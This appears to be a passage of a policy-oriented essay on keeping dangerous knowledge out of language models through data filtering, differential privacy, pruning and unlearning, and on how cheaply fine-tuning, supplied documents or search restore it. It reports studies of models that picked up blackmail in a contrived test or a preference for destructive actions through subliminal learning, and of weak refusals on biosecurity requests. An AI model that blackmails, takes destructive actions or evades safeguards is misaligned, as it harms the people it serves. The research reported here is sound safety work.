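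The memorisation test was easier to pass than it sounds, because most randomly sampled training text appears only once or a few times, and models seldom memorise such text anyway. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead used about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is about twice as large. In one case VaultGemma completed a long code of random-looking characters, which it could hardly have guessed. These results don't violate the guarantee, because it treats each copy of a repeated passage as a separate example.

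A year after VaultGemma's release, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, still used it as their example of a privately pretrained model. They asked several models to write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On scientific topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50% to 51% of ordinary Gemma models' claims. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though all of these articles postdate its training. The researchers found that private models tend to make up facts they haven't learned instead of leaving them out. A developer who limits memorisation this way may therefore also need to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it hasn't learned something.

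They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to test how often a fact must be repeated for a private model to learn it. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each pass. This result probably overstates the difficulty for a large model, because the experiment used very little data and the noise is easier to overcome in large batches. VaultGemma, which was trained in batches of about 518,000 sequences, learned some trivia under a stricter privacy guarantee.

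### Why widely repeated knowledge gets through

In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the guarantee essentially prevents VaultGemma from learning a fact that appears in only one training sequence. The model can generally still provide facts that appear in many sequences.

For a fact that appears in k sequences, the guarantee allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about e²ᵏ, which is about 7.4 for one sequence and 22,000 for five. A person whose address appears on many web pages therefore gets little protection. Sinha and McKenna say that guaranteeing privacy for each user would be better where a developer knows which data belongs to whom, but web text seldom has such labels.

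For most personal data, differential privacy achieves the aim of data minimisation, because it lets a model learn what people have in common but very little about any one of them. But a dangerous skill also consists largely of what many documents have in common, so a model can learn it even if no single document has much effect on the weights. Differential privacy could prevent a model from learning a dangerous detail that appears in only one document, such as a leaked laboratory note, unless the model could infer it from more general knowledge.

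In principle, a developer could apply the guarantee to a whole subject, treating all the virology in the training data as one example. The model would then have to be almost the same as one trained without virology. But the developer would first have to identify every virology document, and could then get the same result more easily by deleting them.

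## Can unwanted skills be separated from wanted ones?

Deleting every virology document keeps virology out of a model only if the model can't infer it from the documents that remain. The deletion is worthwhile only if the skills the developer wants don't depend on virology. Researchers have studied both problems mostly with puzzles and invented facts, which let them know exactly what a model could have learned.

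### Skills that build on simpler skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether a network can learn one narrow skill without learning a broader set. They used a puzzle whose input is four switches followed by 64 bits. Each switch has its own four positions among the 64. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's four positions hold an odd or even number of 1s. When all four switches are on, the answer depends on all 16 positions together. The network has to learn which positions matter.

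The 16-bit puzzle is hard because a partial answer doesn't help. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits can still only guess whether the total is odd or even, because it depends on the last bit. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple puzzles and the combined one, 27 learned the combined puzzle, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined puzzle alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. The successful networks probably solved the simple puzzles in their first layer and combined the answers in their second. Networks with only one such layer learned the combined puzzle less often and much more slowly, which fits this explanation.

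Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. Most real skills are also useful when only partly learned. A model that knows half of French grammar predicts French better than one that knows none, so a missing prerequisite is probably less of a barrier for language models than it was in the puzzle.

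It also matters which skill depends on which. Without the simple puzzles in its training data, the model couldn't learn the combined one, but the simple puzzles don't depend on the combined one. Virology is more like the combined puzzle, because it draws on reading, chemistry and statistics, while a refund assistant's other skills don't draw on it. Reading is more like a simple puzzle, since almost everything else the assistant does depends on it.

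This also makes a filter's mistakes more serious. A network that can solve the four simple puzzles only has to learn how to combine four answers. Similarly, GPT-2 may have picked up basic French from stray quotations because it had already learned much of how sentences work from English. A model expert in the rest of biology may likewise need very little virology text to become useful at virology.

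### Skills that share the same weights

A developer could instead train a broad model and then remove the unwanted skills. The simplest method is pruning, which deletes the nodes that contribute least to the wanted skill. This would work perfectly if every skill had its own nodes.

Michaud and colleagues tested pruning on networks that had learned two families of puzzles, each made up of three simple puzzles and their combination. They tried to keep the ability to solve one combined puzzle and remove the ability to solve the other. Pruning quickly damaged the ability they wanted to keep, and a little more training restored it. But they could often recover part of the unwanted ability too, and how much varied with the network's random starting point.

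They got a cleaner separation by training the network further on the wanted puzzle before pruning it, with an added penalty of

λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of one node's weights),

where Σ adds up the result for all the nodes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction error preserves the nodes that the wanted puzzle uses, while the penalty shrinks the others. Because it treats each node's weights as a group, it tends to remove whole nodes instead of weakening all of them slightly. After this training, the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted puzzle at any level of pruning.

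They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a specialist in Python code. They compared pruning with training a new model from scratch and with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. For a given model size and amount of Python data, pruning gave much better predictions than either alternative. Pruning also did best at recognising handwritten even digits, where only pruned networks consistently reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 nodes.

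However, after some retraining on Python, deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant. The model apparently had no distinct set of Python nodes, or at least none that this method could find.

These results are more useful for efficiency than for safety. The most efficient way to make a narrow model was to start with a broad one, Llama, and the comparison leaves out the data used to train it. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what the pruned models still knew about other subjects, so a model pruned to specialise in Python might still be able to answer questions about viruses.

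Michaud and colleagues also raise the more basic question of whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or relies on a single general method of solving problems. If the skills are separate, a developer should be able to move the wanted ones into a smaller model. If they all come from one method, there may be no way to make a narrow model that is equally strong. There is some evidence that facts and reasoning overlap in models that reason step by step. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that standard methods of removing facts from these models often made them worse at reasoning. The methods also left sensitive information in the written reasoning after removing it from the final answers. But this could be because the methods are crude, so it doesn't prove that the facts and the reasoning are inseparable.

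### Facts that a model can infer

Even a perfect filter leaves indirect evidence, since a description of an ordinary laboratory procedure may hint at a step in a dangerous one. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can piece together such hints during training when no single document contains the answer.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between well-known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They then asked the model which city each label stood for, without letting it write out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time and could also answer questions about the city's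 country and food.

The table shows GPT-3.5's results on this task and four others.

| Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from an unnamed place to known cities | The name of the place | Right 56% of the time |
| Single tosses of a biased coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but its probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 models |
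| Inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | The formula | Gave most of the simple formulas but struggled with more complex ones |
| Outputs from a mixture of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models. They describe the ability as unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complex patterns. GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, which suggests it worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning.

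The city task was easier than rebuilding a missing subject. The model had about 5,000 examples for each place and already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. A model trained without virology has much less knowledge to connect a hint to. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, because those situations would require much more complex reasoning.

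### Stronger models and longer chains

Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German. They then showed it a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked it to name the chatbot. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin, but it struggled to identify the chatbot that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and the one that uses words beginning with vowels.

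Models combine facts more easily if they learned them in pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models couldn't combine two invented facts from fine-tuning without writing out the steps, but sometimes succeeded if one of the facts was real. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models only on real facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such questions correctly, while the much newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini got 34% right when the question linked three facts, but no model did much better than chance with four. Greenblatt notes a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning steps, which would make its scores too high.

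These tests matter most for monitoring, because nobody can read an inference that the model doesn't write down. Someone who only wants the missing fact can let the model reason at length, which makes combining facts much easier. How well a filter works therefore depends partly on how many supporting facts it leaves in the data, and stronger models can do more with them.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured how much else must be removed from a model before a fact can no longer be deduced from what remains. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships, wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others, and tried four unlearning methods on four models. The methods could remove a single fact without much damage, but they either left enough information to deduce it or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.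 The methods worked better on the larger models.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective method, tested on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. In the paper's example, a model made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter novels are siblings can still infer it if it has learned that they share a father, Arthur, or a mother, Molly. The method searches for all such inferences and blocks each one by removing the facts that the model is least confident about.

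Suppose the model's confidence that Arthur is the father is 0.9 for Ron and 0.8 for Ginny, and its confidence that Molly is the mother is 0.95 for Ron and 0.7 for Ginny. Removing the two facts about Ginny breaks both routes with the smallest total confidence removed, 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. It also erases the model's knowledge of who Ginny's parents are. Wang and colleagues report that this approach makes facts much harder to infer than ordinary unlearning does, and damages the model less than removing every supporting fact. But the approach does not block any routes it fails to find.

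Family relationships are especially hard to keep from a model because most of them can be deduced from several others. By contrast, the exact temperature or concentration in a laboratory protocol often can't be deduced from anything else. Filtering out a whole subject also removes most of the related facts a model could use to deduce a missing one, so it may be easier to keep a model from learning virology than from learning one fact about a virus. General principles near the edge of the subject are harder to exclude because neighbouring subjects use them too.

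### What filters remove by accident

Filters can also change what a model learns about subjects the developer wanted to keep. In 2022 OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from text. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that when staff asked for pictures of "a ceo", a test model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

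The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original collection showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased. The frequency of "woman" relative to "man" fell by only about 9%, so a fairly small change in the data as a whole can hide a much larger one for a particular request.

To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, similar images were about four times as common there, so training counted that image four times. This brought the changes in both words' frequency to within 1%. OpenAI loosened the filters for a later model, which also reduced the bias, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

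OpenAI could fix the problem because someone had noticed it and the captions made it easy to measure. A virology filter might remove much of what a model would learn about public health in countries where infectious diseases are common. The model could still do well on general tests, so its developer would have to test for this loss separately.

### Why behaviours survive filtering

Filters that target a behaviour, such as flattery or a taste for risk, have a worse record than filters that target a subject. Willison's *Subliminal Learning* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a model that favoured owls. The original GPT-4.1 named the dolphin as its favourite animal, but the fine-tuned version named the owl. A filter that looked for mentions of animals would have found nothing to remove in the lists.

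Researchers found this effect, called subliminal learning, in models that shared a base model. According to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), later researchers passed on attitudes between different model families through ordinary question-and-answer data, even after paraphrasing all of it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a better filter on training data from a model that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting records. The filter used a language model to look for meaning as well as keywords, but it found only one of 1,200 examples to remove. The preference still passed to the new models, at an average rate of 41.8% compared with 35.5% before. The increase may well be due to chance, because the results varied a lot between training runs.

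In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* found that filtering can also fail when the cause is probably more ordinary. It examined several unwanted behaviours that Gemini models had picked up from fine-tuning on example answers, including doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts. The model showed both behaviours, confusion about dates and blackmail, when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely lost them when other companies' models answered the same prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers with another model's on just the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the confusion about dates, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play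 removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

Deleting the answers that show a behaviour may fail to remove it because the remaining answers contain milder versions, or because they are still consistent with the kind of assistant that would behave that way. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead. The team doubts that subliminal learning was responsible, because the two Gemini models had different starting weights. These results are preliminary. A third behaviour, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model answered them.

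Behaviours can also spread between subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics that had passed a moderation filter. The model's views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of a model trained to make risky financial choices, which described itself as "risk-loving" although its training data never mentioned risk.

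Behaviours are probably harder to filter out than knowledge because they require little new information. A pretrained model can already write a threat, so fine-tuning only has to change how likely it is to do so. Specifying one favourite animal out of a hundred takes less than 7 bits of information, which could easily be spread across thousands of answers. A long laboratory protocol contains far more information, and a model can't supply details that it hasn't learned and can't infer.

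By that argument, a model is unlikely to learn virology from a few lists of numbers, but these experiments didn't test whether it could learn a body of facts from large amounts of unrelated data. A developer who filters a model's pretraining data should therefore be careful about fine-tuning that model on answers from an unfiltered one, especially if both have the same starting weights.

### Which targets look separable

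Specialised factual subjects look like the best targets. In separate experiments, O'Brien, Rathi, Roland and their colleagues greatly reduced what models learned about biology or medicine, with little damage to most other abilities. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained models to predict such text badly. As the models grew, making medical knowledge harder to acquire did less damage to other knowledge. The evidence is fairly strong for models of up to several billion parameters, but weaker for the largest models, which are better at inferring what a filter has removed.

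Computer security is a less promising target because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A developer could probably keep a model from learning the details of known attacks, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of what it needs to find new attacks. Roland and colleagues restricted cybersecurity text but didn't test whether their models could break into computer systems.

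General reasoning doesn't look separable, because nearly every useful task depends on it. It is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to plan an attack while keeping the ability to plan other complicated projects. The direct experimental evidence is limited to artificial puzzles and some collateral damage from unlearning.

Persuasion and understanding people also seem inseparable from wanted skills. A refund assistant, for example, has to recognise when a customer is angry and explain a decision tactfully. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the main filtering experiments didn't try to remove these skills. Leaving out manuals on fraud and manipulation would probably remove some specific techniques, but a model trained on millions of ordinary arguments and apologies might still be almost as persuasive.

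## Does a model stay ignorant after training?

Filtering controls what a model learns in pretraining, but the model's owner can later train it further or give it new documents. If either easily restores the missing knowledge, the safety argument for filtering is much weaker. Researchers have measured how much further training is needed to restore it, and the amount depends heavily on the model, the test and the data available.

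### How long filtered models hold out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the forget domain by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about it for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards offered. But resistance is a matter of degree, and Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same experiment as showing that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance.

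The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own representations of harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking lowered scores on the multiple-choice test slightly more than filtering did. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Companies often fine-tune published models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

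Post-training methods probably fail quickly because, like refusal training, they leave most of the knowledge in the weights. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the missing facts, which takes longer.

Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for filtering, though its size depended on the kind of filter. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's representations of unwanted text towards a random direction. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blank markers in place of medical words needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, while the one trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many.

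Before this fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but its error dropped almost immediately once the fine-tuning began. A developer therefore can't use how ignorant a model looks at release to predict how long it will stay ignorant.

Later work on unlearning has been no more encouraging. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several methods on public models of up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless subjects such as geography and the programming language Perl. None removed a skill selectively and durably. Some models that had stopped answering a question could still recognise the right answer, and some that had unlearned Perl regained at least half of their lost performance from eight examples. Proud and Fram, who work for the AI developer Reflection, conclude that unlearning alone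 can't yet support a safety case for published weights. They also point out that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model, so the realistic aim is to make recovery require substantial resources.

### The protein-model study

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published a test of filtering with less favourable results. They studied protein models, which treat a protein as a string of letters and learn to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights.

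The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using four increasingly broad data filters. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans. The second extended this to viruses that infect any animal, plant or fungus, and the third to all viruses. The broadest also removed other proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

The filtered models predicted non-viral proteins almost exactly as well as the unfiltered models did, but they were worse at viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. One test measured the correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

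In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the increase in prediction error from filtering. It was the family that unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering makes little difference where even an unfiltered model performs badly.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows the computing cost for the widest filter, on the viral proteins that took longest to recover. The researchers assumed a price of $4 an hour for a specialised AI chip.

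| Model size (parameters) | Cost of matching the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Larger models improved more with each step, but they had more to recover, so recovery cost more overall. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, recovery would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000 for a trillion-parameter model, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. The experiment stopped far short of that size, and language models may behave differently. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered language models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, whereas the larger protein models needed more. The two results are hard to compare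 because Rathi and Radford also trained their larger models on more text.

The study has other limits. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same architecture, and they measured predictions about proteins instead of the ability to cause harm. They also tried only one kind of attack, so attacks that need fewer resources may exist. AISI describes filtering as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable".

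Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reached a similar conclusion about biological models. Fine-tuning sometimes restored excluded knowledge quickly, and even without fine-tuning, simple classifiers could detect signs of dual-use knowledge in the models' representations. A model may therefore be able to use the data left after filtering to learn some of what the filter was meant to exclude.

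### Much harder to undo, but still cheap

Filtering can be many times harder to undo than other safeguards and still not be much of a barrier, because the others cost almost nothing to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's full fine-tuning runs took about ten hours on a single chip and cost $50. At the same price per step, undoing a safeguard that fails after 300 steps would cost $1.50, about 33 times less.

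A filtered model can recover the missing subject with relatively little training because it has already learned nearly everything else. O'Brien's attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. An attacker has to teach the model only the missing subject, not English, chemistry or general biology. More precise filtering preserves more of the neighbouring knowledge for honest users, but this probably also makes the missing subject easier to learn.

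O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run several thousand. They expect finding good data to be harder. They fine-tuned their models on the ready-made collection of papers behind their word list, part of a package of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker without such a collection might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless papers, but nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

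The estimates for protein models also leave out the cost of finding data, which is more justified here because most of the relevant sequences are public. Filtering them out of the training data does little to stop someone who can download them. The study still gives some support for controlling access to data. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. A model therefore seems to need data on a family to become good at it, although further training on permitted data recovered part of the loss.

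Private data would be a much better target for filtering. If a laboratory kept new results private, a model trained without them would stay ignorant of them for as long as attackers couldn't get them. A developer who filters public text also creates a sorted collection of what an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their filtered data and model weights.

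### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering removes training data about a subject but doesn't discourage the model from learning it elsewhere. DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, adds active suppression to filtering. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

They first ranked the training documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. They then pretrained the model on the remaining text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one suppression step on the removed documents that made up the most medical 5% of the original tokens. A suppression step changes the weights in the opposite direction from an ordinary step, so the model gets worse at predicting medical text.

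On its own, this could also damage skills that medicine shares with other subjects. The 50 ordinary steps that follow give the model a chance to repair whatever it needs for the rest of the text. Glarou and Jaggi think this may be why this simple method worked better than the six more elaborate ones they compared it with.

Training software keeps running averages of past adjustments to a model and uses them to calculate the next one. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared the same averages, the models looked far more ignorant of medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also did much more damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

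To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering tokens | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
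| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required more than 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone, up from about three times at the smallest. The largest DETER model did slightly worse than the document-filtered one on questions about general subjects and biology, but it retained more biology knowledge than the model trained with token filtering.

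But 2.09 million tokens is very little text, equivalent to perhaps a few hundred research papers, or about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data. Processing it would cost roughly four cents at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume. Every model in the experiment reached the target, and Glarou and Jaggi describe the amounts as small in absolute terms.

The target may also have been easy to reach. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, while both the fine-tuning and the test used medical papers. Some of the rapid improvement probably came from learning how such papers are written rather than learning medicine. This may help explain why only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning overcame document filtering here, while O'Brien and colleagues, who tested factual knowledge, used 305 million. These token counts are useful for comparing methods within one experiment but not across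 experiments.

When Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning their two largest DETER models well past the target, the models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but by the end they did no worse than models with token filtering. The 20-fold advantage is therefore good evidence that suppression slows relearning, but it may overstate how much longer a model would lack usable medical knowledge. An obvious next step is to combine suppression with token filtering, which nobody has reported trying.

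### Information from outside the model

Someone who wants help from a filtered model may be able to put the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget domain. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

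Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complemented filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, no combination of defences worked.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is a fair point when the answer appears in a single paragraph, as it did in their test. It is less reassuring when an agent can use tools over many steps, because the agent could read hundreds of papers and explain how they fit together. A filtered model might do this worse than one trained on the subject, but the test doesn't measure the difference.

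Search can restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, made small language models forget facts about public figures and copyrighted books, then ran them as agents with tools such as web search. The table gives scores for how closely the models' answers matched the forgotten facts.

| Subject | Before unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
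|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Copyrighted books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

With tools, the unlearned model answered questions about public figures better than the original model did without tools. The unlearned model had been trained on the facts and may have kept traces of them, so a model trained on filtered data could be worse at searching for them. But a famous person's biography is easy to look up whether or not a model was ever trained on it.

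Chen and colleagues responded by also training the models not to search for the forgotten facts or reveal them. This reduced the score for public figures from 68.6 to 47.5, still slightly above the score without tools. The training restricts the models' behaviour without removing their ability to find the facts, and someone with the weights might be able to train the restriction away, as with other refusals.

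An agent can also store what it finds. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting information from an agent's current prompt leaves copies in its logs, summaries and caches. A company that wants an agent to stay ignorant of a subject must therefore check all of these as well as the model's weights.

The largest published test of a filtered model with both further training and web access comes from OpenAI. The company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues then trained the model, with web browsing, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. According to OpenAI's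 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it did not reach the company's "High" level of biological risk, and another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

These results supported OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but they provide little evidence of the filter's effect. OpenAI reported no unfiltered version for comparison, so the model may have fallen short because of the filter or because it was generally less capable. The test also measured what a 2025 model could do with web access, and a newer agent could make better use of the same pages.

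More capable models may also work out facts that nobody gives them. Models can already infer some missing facts during training, and writing out their reasoning helps them combine several clues. An agent could search for harmless background material, notice what is missing and try to deduce it. Exact laboratory details would probably be the hardest to work out.

This possibility makes it hard to apply the filtering results to the strongest models. O'Brien's models had 6.9 billion parameters and weren't trained as assistants, and the protein models can't search or reason in words. The experiments show that filtering can keep knowledge out of the weights of models like these, but not how long an agent that can do its own research would remain unable to help.

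### Published weights and served models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model, connect it to any search tool, or do both. Filtering the training data is especially valuable for these models because it is one of the few safeguards that survives ordinary fine-tuning. But even if recovering the filtered knowledge is expensive, filtering may protect the public only until one person does it and publishes the restored model, which everyone else can then download for free.

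A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore ask who could obtain the removed data, as well as how many steps the model resisted. Filtering offers the most protection when the data is scarce and the model is too weak to find or work out the missing facts. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that if the sequences withheld from a protein model are all public, developers may also need to control access to the model or to the data.

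A company that serves a model from its own computers has more control. Customers can't change the weights unless the company offers fine-tuning, and then it can inspect their training data. It can also block particular websites and check what the model retrieves. O'Brien's combined attack needs both fine-tuning and supplied documents, so a company that doesn't offer fine-tuning can still benefit from circuit breaking against supplied documents.

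Many deployed models rely on safeguards rather than ignorance of dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship model was highly capable on biology tests. OpenAI limits its use with refusal training and separate classifiers. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers made up for the early version's weak refusals. A model's refusals can therefore weaken from one version to the next, a risk that ignorance of the subject would reduce.

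Filtering a served model's training data also limits what a thief gets with the weights, but it may not remove enough knowledge to replace the other safeguards. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the models' margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, while preserving useful abilities.

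When a company runs a filtered model on its own servers, the model's ability to use information it is given can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get informed answers, and the company could withdraw that access at any time. This would work only if the company also controlled what the model could find elsewhere, since an open web search might give everyone much of the same information.

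## Can a general-purpose model have a limiting purpose?

A necessity test can exclude material only if the stated purpose is narrow enough to make some material irrelevant. For an assistant that handles refunds, the test excludes virology because the assistant doesn't need it. But if the purpose is to develop a general-purpose model, almost any document passes, since some user might ask about its subject. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. European regulators have therefore had to decide what counts as a purpose for a model intended for almost any use.

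### Purposes that regulators accept

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has published guidance on stating a purpose for AI training data. If a system has one planned use, that use determines the purpose of the training. In the CNIL's example, a developer trains software to measure how crowded trains are, using photographs taken on board. A developer can also plan several uses, as long as it specifies each one.

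The developer of a general-purpose system must state the system's type and its reasonably foreseeable capabilities. The CNIL considers "development of a generative AI model" too vague a purpose. It would accept developing a large language model that can answer questions, write letters, reports and computer code, and translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and its example leaves this list open with "etc."

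Such a description gives people a rough idea of what a developer will do with their data, but it hardly limits what the model learns. It lists things the model can do with text without restricting the subjects, so it applies equally to a model that answers questions about viruses and one that answers questions about trains.

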